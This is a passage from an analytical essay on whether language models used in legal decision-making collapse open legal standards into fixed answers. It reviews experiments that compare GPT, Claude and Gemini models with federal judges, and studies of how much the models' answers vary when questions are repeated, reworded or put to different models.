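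The reply assumes that the user knows the term is open. A judge will probably know this about "reasonable", but an applicant reading about "good cause" may not. Users also can't rely on the model to warn them. Dong and colleagues asked models to rate the ambiguity of some policies that sounded decisive but divided raters, and others that sounded vague but did not divide them. The models ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Dong and colleagues designed the test to expose this weakness, so it shows that models can make such mistakes, but not how often they do.

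If post-training has strongly favoured one reading, the model may also present the other poorly, as experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest. This may be easy to repair. When they gave one badly affected model some extra training in recognising which answer expressed which view, its success at giving either side's answer on request rose from near zero to over 90%, while it mostly kept its default. Making the model's output more random is less promising because it adds more incoherence than novelty, according to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026).

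### Where the judgment goes

An official who receives five readings of "good cause" still has to choose one. Coan and Surden generalise this point into a "law of conservation of judgment". They argue that a model can only move, not remove, the value judgments in constitutional interpretation, for example to the person who selects the model, writes the prompt or tells the model which theory of interpretation to follow.

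Coan and Surden illustrated this by asking two models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to decide two disputes that had reached the US Supreme Court, one about abortion and one about race in university admissions. Of the four prompts for each dispute, one named no theory of interpretation, one asked for a liberal approach, and two asked for originalism, which follows the meaning a text had for the public when it became law. The two models agreed with each other on all eight prompts. But on abortion, both rejected the constitutional right when given a short instruction to be an originalist, and upheld it when a longer instruction stressed that the original meaning is often unclear. When Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments, both models reversed every decision.

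The test was small, and Coan and Surden offer it only as an illustration. It supports part of the argument about collapse, because two companies' models gave matching answers to identical prompts. But it also counts against the idea that models fix a term's meaning, because adding a few sentences to the prompt changed the result. A ministry would close the term if it wrote one prompt for every office. The term would stay open if each judge wrote their own, although some judges might not realise how much they had decided by their choice of words.

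Something may be lost even when judgment is conserved because, as Coan and Surden say, it can become more concentrated. When one person writes the prompt that a hundred officials use to decide what good cause means, that person's single judgment replaces the hundred they would have made separately, and has much greater effect than any one of them. This concentration matters for political compromise, which depends on who decides, and for moral learning, which depends on how many people do some of the thinking.

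### Observations that would test the argument

A fair test of whether models close open terms would compare many of their answers with the range of views among people. One answer is not enough evidence, because a judge gives a single answer too. Researchers could give a panel of experienced officials a set of borderline cases about good cause, put the same cases to several models many times, and calculate the disagreement score for both groups. If the officials scored close to 1 and the models close to 0, the models would be closing a question that people still regard as open. If the scores were similar, the claim about uniformity would fail. The cases would also need to differ in relevant ways, since a model that gives different answers to different facts is doing what a standard requires.

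Gur-Arieh and colleagues make their argument harder to test by treating both agreement and disagreement as signs of collapse. They discuss an experiment in which models applied a rule about what benefits humanity and disagreed in 85% of the scenarios, and they add that agreement might have been more troubling. Either result could hide a value choice from users, but disagreement between models would be evidence against monoculture, in which models impose one reading everywhere. To find out whether models hide value choices, researchers would have to check whether written decisions mention the rejected reading and whether the people affected can challenge the chosen one.

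Offices that adopt a model could also provide evidence. It would support the argument if officials began to accept a narrower range of excuses with no change in the statute or case law, or if later decisions cited the model's wording as if it were the law. It would count against lock-in if an appeal tribunal adopted the lenient reading and the system promptly followed it in new cases, perhaps faster than officials with settled habits would have.

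## Experiments comparing language models with judges

To test whether a language model treats a question as settled when people consider it open, researchers need to compare the model with people, ideally judges. Judges rarely volunteer for experiments, but two American studies recruited federal judges, and later researchers gave the same cases to language models. In one study, some judges applied a rule and others a standard to the same car accident, so that study bears directly on how a model treats an open term.

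### The accident case

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictional lawsuit in which the only question was which state's law applied. The plaintiff had suffered severe injuries in a car that her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

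The two friends lived in one of these states and had the accident in the other. Rodgers then moved to a third state, where Parker sued him. A federal court in a case like this follows the local doctrine on which state's law to apply, and the experiment used two doctrines. Judges who sat in Wyoming had to follow a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. Judges who sat in South Dakota had to follow a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. Under the standard, a judge considers where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. Klerman and Spamann took the standard to favour the law of the state where both friends lived, because South Dakota's Supreme Court had applied the law of the parties'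 shared home in two earlier cases.

The experiment also varied which party deserved sympathy. A sympathetic party might be a paramedic, and an unsympathetic one might be a drug dealer. The two courts, two accident locations and two choices of sympathetic party made eight conditions, and each judge saw one of them.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same documents to OpenAI's GPT-5 25 times in each condition. The model had to answer "Kansas" or "Nebraska" and explain its choice in a paragraph. The table combines the two versions of each case that differed only in who was sympathetic.

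| Court | Place of accident | Home of both parties | Expected answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

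GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Sympathy for either party had no measurable effect on the judges' answers or the model's.

The judges followed the rule 77% of the time and the standard 46% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant in a simple comparison. In a regression that gives the eight conditions equal weight, the gap is 32 percentage points and barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 62 points. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published abstract they called it "at best weak evidence". The cautious wording is better, since only 13 judges decided under the rule.

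Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Gave the expected answer | Followed the rule more than the standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Yes |
| o4-mini | 79% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Yes |
| Federal judges | 52% | In the regression only |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No |
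| GPT-4.1 | 50% | No, the reverse |

GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never followed the rule because it applied the law of the parties' shared home wherever the court sat. A model can therefore score 100% under this standard without weighing one connection against another. GPT-5 must have read the law more carefully, since it switched its answer when the court changed, but its score does not show that it weighed the connections.

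Posner and Saran expect models to keep getting closer to following formal law perfectly. The trend in their results is uneven, because GPT-4.1 came out about a year after GPT-4o and did much worse. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger models have since come out.

The researchers also checked whether the answers might have been in GPT-5's training data. When they showed the model the case documents and asked which academic project used them, it could not identify the project and sometimes confidently credited it to Cass Sunstein. Telling the model that it was in an experiment did not change its decisions.

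### The judges' reluctance to apply the cap

If every judge had given the expected answer, 46% would have applied Kansas law and its cap, but only 31% did. Posner and Saran suspect that the judges wanted to do justice. The documents described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have left her with a third of what a court had found she was owed. Many judges dislike such caps. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment. In *Bias in Choice of Law*, Klerman (2023) also found some bias towards plaintiffs in a large database of real vehicle accident cases.

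A judge who wants to avoid the cap should find it easier under a standard than under a rule, and the results point that way. The share of judges who applied the cap was 8 percentage points below the legal expectation under the rule and 17 points below it under the standard. But Wyoming had only 13 judges, so 8 points is a single judge. Judges also applied the cap equally often in both courts, 31% of the time. The shortfalls differ because the designers thought the law called for the cap in 38% of the Wyoming cases and 48% of the South Dakota ones.

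Two of the five judges who should have applied the cap under Wyoming's rule refused, and both invoked a "public policy exception" in their written reasons. Under South Dakota's standard, 17 of the 23 judges who should have applied the cap did not, and none of the 17 mentioned the exception. Judges who avoided the cap under the rule had to explain why they were departing from the rule, while judges applying the standard could reach the same result by describing the parties' connections with Nebraska.

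Some of the 17 judges were probably just mistaken. Nine of them wrote that the two friends lived in different states because Rodgers had moved after the accident, but under the law, what matters is where they lived when it happened. Another nine judges departed from the standard in the opposite direction by applying the cap when they should not have, and five of them made the same mistake. So 14 of the 26 departures involved a plain misreading, and at most 12 look like a deliberate use of the standard's flexibility.

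GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 departures. All 21 came under the standard and avoided the cap. Seven of its opinions cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason to apply Nebraska law. Those opinions were more candid than the judges were, which matters because a party who knows that a decision rested on the cap can argue about that on appeal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no tendency to avoid the cap.

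### Whether the standard had one right answer

Posner and Saran doubt that the standard allowed only one answer, and a perfect score under it means little if it allowed more. South Dakota took its standard from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law written by legal experts. A comment in the Restatement about parties who share a home state uses hedged language, that "it would seem that this state is likely" to have the most significant relationship. The documents that the judges received also allowed a court to apply another state's law for several reasons, including its opinion of which state had the better law.

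One judge who chose Kansas pointed out that Rodgers had rented the car there, the accident happened there and Parker was treated there. The judge considered the shared home in Nebraska "trivial" by comparison. The opinion wrongly suggests that Rodgers had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison, but the judge was counting and weighing connections, as the standard requires. If this judge was entitled to choose Kansas, GPT-5's 100% under the standard measures how uniform its answers were, not whether they were more correct than the judges'.

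Klerman and Spamann acknowledged that the shared home had arguably "morphed into a rule" in South Dakota's courts, although the Restatement's wording still left room for a judge who didn't want to follow that rule. Coenen and others call this process rulification. How far it had gone determines whether GPT-5 only followed what the state's courts had already settled or gave a single answer to a question that was still open.

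The judges' answers give some support to the second possibility. Dong and colleagues used a disagreement score that runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when opinion is evenly split. The South Dakota judges scored 0.92 when the accident was in Kansas and 0.77 when it was in Nebraska, while GPT-5 scored 0 both times. One would expect these scores if the model settled an open question. But the judges' misreading of where Rodgers lived inflates their disagreement.

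The 200 runs are also more like one judge deciding the same case 200 times than a panel of 200 judges, as Posner and Saran accept. This limits what the experiment shows about language models in general. It matters less for predicting what would happen if every court in a state consulted the same model, because the courts' answers would also all come from one model.

In an opinion that Posner and Saran reprint, GPT-5 addressed the losing side's case. It chose Nebraska law but acknowledged that the driving and the injury had both happened in Kansas, and it briefly explained why it rejected the defendant's main precedent. The losing party could have used these passages to argue an appeal.

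Another weakness is that the rule and the standard differed in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule selected the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard, as the designers read it, selected the law of the shared home. A judge who preferred the law of the place of the accident would therefore seem to follow the rule in Wyoming but not the standard in South Dakota. Some judges may have had this preference, since 26 of the 48 in South Dakota applied the law of the accident state. When the accident happened in Nebraska, this preference and a dislike of the cap led to the same answer, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

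A cleaner test would compare South Dakota's standard with a rule that also selects the shared home. European Union law has a similar rule for cross-border accidents. Researchers could also add connections with the other state one at a time, such as an insurance policy, a job or a long hospital stay. A model that treats the standard as open should change its answer at some point. If it still chose the shared home when almost every other connection was with the other state, it would be applying a rule that the Restatement's drafters chose not to write.

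### The war-crimes case

These experiments try to distinguish between two ways of judging. *Formalism* means deciding by the stated legal materials alone, whatever one thinks of the result. *Legal realism* is the view that judges also respond to fairness, policy and other considerations outside the stated law.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested which of these better describes federal judges by giving 31 of them an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The legal question was whether he could be guilty without having "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Half the judges received an earlier decision that required specific direction, and half received one that did not. The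 defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the defendant's character had a large one. The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often, by 45 percentage points, and none of them mentioned his character in their written reasons. Law professors in a survey had predicted that the precedent would matter more. When Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students, the students mostly followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character.

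In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The model behaved like the students and differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs and about nine in ten students upheld it, but only four in ten judges did.

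GPT-4o could not process all the documents at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran think the summaries may have left out subtle details about the defendant. They ran the case another fourteen times with different models and settings. Twelve of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', and the two exceptions both came from GPT-4.1. Some of the models that read the full documents responded to the defendant's character, though one of them was harsher to the sympathetic man.

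We know less about the judges than these comparisons suggest. In both experiments, the evidence that models follow the formal law is considerably stronger than the evidence about what the judges followed. The evidence that sympathy sways judges comes from 31 judges, and the accident experiment, with almost twice as many, found no such effect. The judges in the war-crimes case also upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when following the precedent meant reversing it, which neither formalism nor realism would predict.

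We learn less about open terms from the war-crimes experiment than from the accident case, because the experiment did not vary how open the law was. Both precedents gave a clear answer, although neither was binding. The experiment does suggest how a model might behave when it has the authority to depart from an earlier decision. Courts need that authority to correct a bad reading of an open term.

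### Attempts to prompt realism

A court that wanted a less formalist model might ask for one. Posner and Saran tried several ways to get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges.

The researchers first asked the model to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 in three of the four versions and 17 in the other, so the precedent and the defendant apparently had almost no effect on its prediction. They then told it to take sympathy into account because real judges often do. The model wrote about the defendant's remorse, dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt and upheld convictions even more often than before.

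Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Fuller's 1949 story, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about whether trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion to survive are guilty of murder. GPT-4o reasonably predicted that two of the five judges would uphold the war-crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when told to adopt each philosophy itself, the model upheld the conviction every time. When adopting legal realism, it explained why the existing law was good policy.

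Sympathy for the defendant had a measurable effect with only one prompt, which asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Precedent also had a stronger effect with this prompt than before. Posner and Saran regard the effect of sympathy as a step towards the judges' behaviour, but by their own description the model was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

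Posner and Saran suggest that language models have learned the "official story" of judging, in which legal reasons determine results. Judges explain their decisions by citing statutes and precedents, textbooks describe the law in the same way, and the models are trained on these texts. Training on more judicial opinions would not change this, since no judge in the experiment wrote about sympathy. Another explanation is that developers have trained the models to respect the rule of law.

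These failures do not show that a model cannot use discretion that the law gives it. The prompts asked GPT-4o to be swayed by something legally irrelevant to guilt, and many people would want a judge to refuse. A statute that lets officials accept late applications for "good cause", by contrast, makes the applicant's circumstances relevant. A model might consider those circumstances carefully even if it would not let pity for a war criminal affect its verdict. In Coan and Surden's small test, changing the instructions about how to read the Constitution was enough to reverse the models' decisions.

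### Law and justice without a balance

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied cases in which applying the rule conflicts with doing justice in the particular circumstances. They ran six experiments based on short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from lay people, legal professionals (including judges) and three language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

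Unlike the human participants, the models did not balance law against justice. When instructed to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Having to give reasons and seeing precedents each affected the human participants' decisions but had little effect on the models'.

Suppose a benefits office has a strict deadline. One applicant misses it by a day because of an emergency operation, and another misses it by six months. An official told to follow the law might still look for a way to accept the first application, and an official told to be fair might still hesitate over the second. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a model told to follow the law would refuse the first and a model told to be fair would accept the second, so whoever wrote the instruction would have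 decided both cases in advance.

Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had tried similar prompts on GPT-4o without success, so the effect probably depends on the type of case.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to open terms. In the experiments, justice was a reason to depart from the law. Terms such as "good cause" and "reasonable" make fairness part of the law, so a model that follows the law to the letter should take fairness into account. But a model may have learned to associate "follow the law" with strictness, and would then read open terms strictly too. An experiment could test this by giving a model the same facts under a fixed deadline and under a deadline with a "good cause" exception, and measuring how much the applicant's circumstances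 affect its decision in each case.

Experiments described on Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, found similar rigidity outside the courtroom. When one party to a contract ran into real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. Many business relationships depend on people not insisting on all their contractual rights, and Raban would count this among the shared expectations that the law should follow.

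### Less variation than among people

Katz and Zamir's models also varied much less than people did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those that 123 retired judges had given in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences again varied significantly less than the judges'.

Legislators usually allow a wide range of sentences for one crime because offences differ. They have no obvious reason to want two judges to give different sentences for the same facts. When a model gives one sentence for identical facts, it removes variation that few people would defend. The law would lose something if the model also gave the same sentence when relevant facts differed, but two cases are too few to test for that.

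Disagreement between judges is still useful when the law is unsettled, because a higher court can see the arguments for each reading. In South Dakota, a model that always chose the shared home would end that disagreement.

### Whether judges are the right benchmark

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o is the better judge, because law students decided the war-crimes case much as the model did, and few people think that students would make better judges than professionals. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked an audience in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

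This argument is weaker than it sounds because experience doesn't necessarily make judges better at reading a precedent and applying it within an hour, a task students practise for exams. Experience may make judges better at assessing witnesses, managing trials or noticing when a lawyer has left something out. The students may have done this task well and still be unfit for the rest of a judge's job, and the same could be true of a model.

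*Judge AI* also discusses a study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. A statistical model using the information available to the judges predicted the risk better than they did, and could have reduced jailing by about 42% with no increase in crime. A formalist would say the judges were defeating the statute's purpose. A realist may reply that judges keep the law acceptable to the public by softening statutes that would otherwise produce bad results. Posner and Saran add that few important disputes depend on a single quantity, and that most states let judges weigh several factors in bail decisions.

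The distinction between rules and standards matters to this dispute. A judge who ignores Wyoming's rule to avoid the cap overrides a choice made in the state's law, whereas a judge who weighs the parties' connections under South Dakota's standard is following the state's law, even if a colleague reaches a different result. Strict obedience is easy to defend where the law fixes the answer. Where the law leaves the answer open, following it requires judgment, and applying a fixed formula is no more faithful to it. The experiments count departures under rules and standards alike as errors, so their overall scores favour whoever treats standards as rules.

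Some critics would object to using language models as judges even if the models performed well in experiments. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that judging by language model is politically illegitimate because it leaves no room for human discretion. When a court asks a model for the "ordinary meaning" of a law, it replaces its own final decision about what the law is with a prediction of what many people would say. A more accurate model would still be making a prediction. Posner, who has a similar instinct, said in his lecture that a person should "flip the coin" in close cases so that others can dispute the result.

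People can argue with a judge only about reasons the judge reveals. The judges in the war-crimes case did not mention the defendant's character, and the 17 who avoided the cap in South Dakota did not mention the cap. Posner objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but his own experiments give reason to suspect the same of judges. Human discretion has the advantage that somebody is responsible for it and a higher court can question it, but these experiments give little reason to think it is also transparent.

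Judges may use discretion more mechanically than its defenders suppose. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites findings that simple decision trees, which apply a few yes-or-no tests in sequence, can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. An open term lets judges consider everything relevant, but if they often rely on a few cues, they do not always do so.

Researchers have begun to look for other benchmarks. The sentencing study cautiously used the judges' average sentence as a proxy for the correct one. An average works poorly for an open term with two defensible readings, because it hides the disagreement and may fall on a position that nobody holds. *JusticeAxis* (2026) places judging between rigid application of rules and discretion with no basis in law, and scores models against three references written by lawyers. This usefully treats excessive rigidity as a fault too,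 but the score depends on the lawyers' idea of good judgment. Katz's page proposes measuring accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness instead of relying on a single correct answer. Sensitivity seems the most important of these for open terms, if it means that a decision changes when a relevant fact changes.

### What written cases leave out

Invented cases let researchers change one fact at a time, whereas real cases differ in many ways at once. Models may also have seen real judgments in training, and most real disputes settle before a judge writes anything.

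But the judges in these experiments worked under a time limit, without clerks or colleagues, and knew that nobody would appeal. Klerman and Spamann's findings fit earlier research suggesting that law constrains judges only weakly without appeals and public scrutiny. Real courts have both, so 52% probably understates how often judges follow the law in real cases. The experiments may also overstate how often judges misread a simple fact, such as where Rodgers lived when he crashed.

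A written case also gives participants the facts in advance. Klerman and Spamann wrote the findings about Parker and Rodgers, so everyone received the same list of possible connections with Kansas and Nebraska. At a real trial, somebody has to find out that Rodgers rented the car in Kansas and see that it might matter. Hart's argument from limited foresight depends on a decision-maker who can do this. An experiment that supplies all the relevant facts cannot show whether a model would have noticed them or asked for more.

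Each participant also decided the case without seeing the others' decisions. In a legal system, lawyers cite one decision when arguing the next case, which is how both rulification and lock-in happen. GPT-5 chose the shared home in 100 South Dakota runs, but no run could influence another, and no lawyer could adapt to the pattern. Researchers could study these effects by giving each new judge or model the earlier decisions as precedents, then measuring how quickly the range of answers narrows and whether a strong contrary case can widen it again.

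## Experiments on whether language models agree about open terms

GPT-5 never changed its answer when Posner and Saran gave it the same South Dakota case repeatedly, but GPT-4o sometimes did. One model's consistency therefore cannot show whether language models agree on what an open term means. Researchers have tested this by repeating a question word for word, rewording it, and putting it to different models. Newer models seem to vary less across repeated or reworded questions, but different models can still give opposite answers.

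### Repeating a question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, started with 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case to about 660 words, changed the names so that other models would not recognise it, and set out the best arguments for each side. The researchers then asked three models from autumn 2024, set to be as predictable as possible, which party should win, and repeated each question 20 times.

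| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

One different answer in 20 was enough to count as a change. A split of 19 to 1 scores only 0.19 on the disagreement measure that Dong and colleagues use, and GPT-4o and Gemini gave nearly unanimous answers to many questions. The percentages therefore show how often these models' answers varied, however slightly.

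A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments. In one case, the question was whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and all three models upheld it in some runs and rejected it in others. Two good judges might also disagree about that, but a litigant whose case goes to a model once gets whichever answer comes up. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge who lost his post after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin.

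*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT 100 times whether "landscaping" includes installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT answered yes 68 times. It said 18 times that the work could count, though not in the traditional sense, and 14 times that it could count under certain conditions. It never gave a flat no, so the answers varied mostly in how far they indicated that the case was borderline. A judge who asked only once would probably not have learned that the case was borderline.

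### Rewording a question

Waldon and colleagues tested whether small changes in wording affected the answers of Ministral-8B, a small 2024 model from the French company Mistral. They used two phrases that a federal judge had already asked chatbots about. For example, when they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", the model answered that it can be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it answered that such work is not typically landscaping.

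The other phrase was "physically restrained", from a sentencing guideline, and the dispute was whether it covers a robber who keeps people still by pointing a gun at them. When asked for the ordinary meaning, the model described physical force, ropes and confinement. When asked what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase, it added the feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically. Critics have long accused judges of choosing whichever dictionary supports the result they want, and Waldon and colleagues warn that judges could choose prompts in the same way. They tested one small model and took one answer per prompt, so they showed that a prompt's wording can change the answer but not how often it does.

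Larger experiments have tried to measure how often rewording a question changes a model's answer. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the legal scholar Jonathan Choi used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. Choi found that the models' answers depended heavily on the wording, and also on how developers had trained the model and how the researcher converted its output into an answer. According to *Prompting from the bench*, some of the paraphrases changed the meaning as well as the style, so part of the variation may have been reasonable.

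*Prompting from the bench* avoided this problem by keeping the content fixed. The researchers took 138 short disputes from an earlier study of how people read insurance policies. One dispute was whether damage to a satnav counts as damage to a car "accessory". They asked about each dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or by asking whether the customer was *not* covered. They put all nine versions to 15 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 and a late-2024 version of Llama 3.

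Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine wordings. That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Some were tiny, and three of them gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plainest version of the question. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, a double negative that many people would also get wrong. GPT-4 did much better than the rest, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But a lawyer could still have reversed its answer in almost every dispute by choosing the wording carefully.

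### Which instabilities remain

The researchers chose mostly basic models to test the claim that a huge amount of training text is enough to teach a model what words ordinarily mean. The results are a poor guide to newer models, which go through much more post-training and can work through a problem before answering. *Prompting from the bench* describes a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on similar disputes. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers were fairly robust to rewording but still matched people's poorly.

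Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, similarly conclude that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than small models but still sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to say yes or no.

Reasoning may also make models more consistent when someone repeats a question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave 50 of their questions to o1, an early reasoning model, and its answer changed on 28% of them (±12 percentage points). That was probably an improvement on GPT-4o, although o1 ran with more built-in randomness. Posner and Saran's finding that GPT-5 was perfectly consistent also suggests this, but they used only one lawsuit, on which the state's courts had already leaned towards an answer. Researchers would need to rerun the 500 divided cases with 2026 models to learn whether instability has disappeared on hard questions.

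A model that no longer changes its answer is not necessarily more accurate. When people regard a question as open, the model may have settled more firmly on one reading, as the argument about ambiguity collapse predicts.

### Asking different models

The three models from 2024 often agreed on the divided appeals. Claude and GPT-4o chose the same party 79% of the time, and Gemini agreed with each of them 70% to 72% of the time. Two judges picked at random from a panel that split two to one will agree only a third of the time, but this comparison is unfair to the judges because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme selected cases in which judges had disagreed. They also suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, which would have pushed all the models the same way.

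The models were much further apart on a question about business ethics. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes a 2025 working paper that Vanderbilt University's law school featured on its website. Rizner and his co-author Matthew Krzus work at Filevine, which sells legal AI. They collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and damages would fully compensate the other party.

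In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, and Rizner suggests that they differed in their values. GPT-5's advice fits Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that a duty to keep a contract only means having to pay damages for breaking it. Claude's advice is closer to Shiffrin's view that deliberate breach wrongs the other party even if the party who breaks the contract pays damages.

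The models were advising on a choice that contract law largely leaves to the parties, not interpreting an open term. But the same values would affect how a model interprets a duty of "good faith", and the experiment shows how much leading models can disagree when the law does not dictate an answer.

The models also responded differently when instructed to act as the client's attorney. Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often, and GPT-5 still recommended it every time. A law firm therefore could not correct for the difference between models by giving them all the same instruction.

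One influence did work in the same direction on average. The models recommended breach more often, by 8.9 points, if the contract specified in advance how much a party would owe for breaking it. The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had found the same pattern in people, who seem to treat a stated price as permission to breach.

### Reasonable quantities

The largest comparison of models on the word "reasonable" found more agreement. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six companies for 25 quantities that the law might judge by reasonableness, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. Each model answered each question 20 times and was told to give only a number. The researchers also recruited 500 people online, asking about half of them the same questions and the other half for the ideal quantities.

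The table shows the median answers to five of the questions. The spread is the distance from the median within which half of the answers lie.

| Quantity | People's median | Models' median | Spread among people | Spread among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |
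| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 25 | 10 |

Most of the models' answers fell within the range of human answers. Patel and colleagues conclude that models' answers match people's judgments fairly well but vary less, and that models sometimes treat a standard as a fixed rule. Of the 22 questions for which the researchers list the spread of both groups' answers, however, the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13, equally spread on four and further apart on five.

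The clearest case of a fixed rule was the notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, where nearly every model answered 24 hours. The models may have learned this number from the law. California, for example, presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice unless someone shows otherwise. US federal law also gives the government 90 days to remove an immigrant after a final order, the same as the models' median for detention. People who did not know these rules had to rely on their own sense of what is fair.

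This possibility complicates another finding. Patel and colleagues report that the models leaned towards the government, and perhaps towards corporations, because they accepted longer detention, longer waits for trial and longer bans on working for a competitor. Some of that lean may come from knowledge of existing law. It would still matter in court, because a jury deciding what is reasonable is supposed to bring in the community's view, which a model fails to do if it repeats a statutory number from a related area of law. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

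The questions included almost no facts. An official deciding whether a traffic stop took too long would want to know why the police stopped the car and what they found. The experiment therefore shows the number a model starts from, which is what someone asking a chatbot a quick question will get. It does not show whether the model would change that number when the facts justified a different one.

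### Predicting what people think is reasonable

Some scholars would use models only to estimate public opinion and leave the decision to a judge. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether leading models of the time could make such estimates by repeating three published experiments on ordinary people's legal judgments. Each session with a model has no memory of earlier ones, so Arbel treated thousands of sessions as separate participants and randomly assigned each to one version of a story. The models therefore couldn't compare versions and adjust their answers to what the experimenter seemed to want. Arbel collected about 10,000 simulated decisions.

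The models reproduced several patterns that people had shown in the original experiments and that differ from what law students learn. Their judgments of negligence depended more on whether other people take a precaution than on whether its benefits exceed its costs. In their answers, a lie about the basic nature of a transaction undermined consent more than a lie about a detail that mattered greatly to the victim, and hidden fees were more enforceable than fair.

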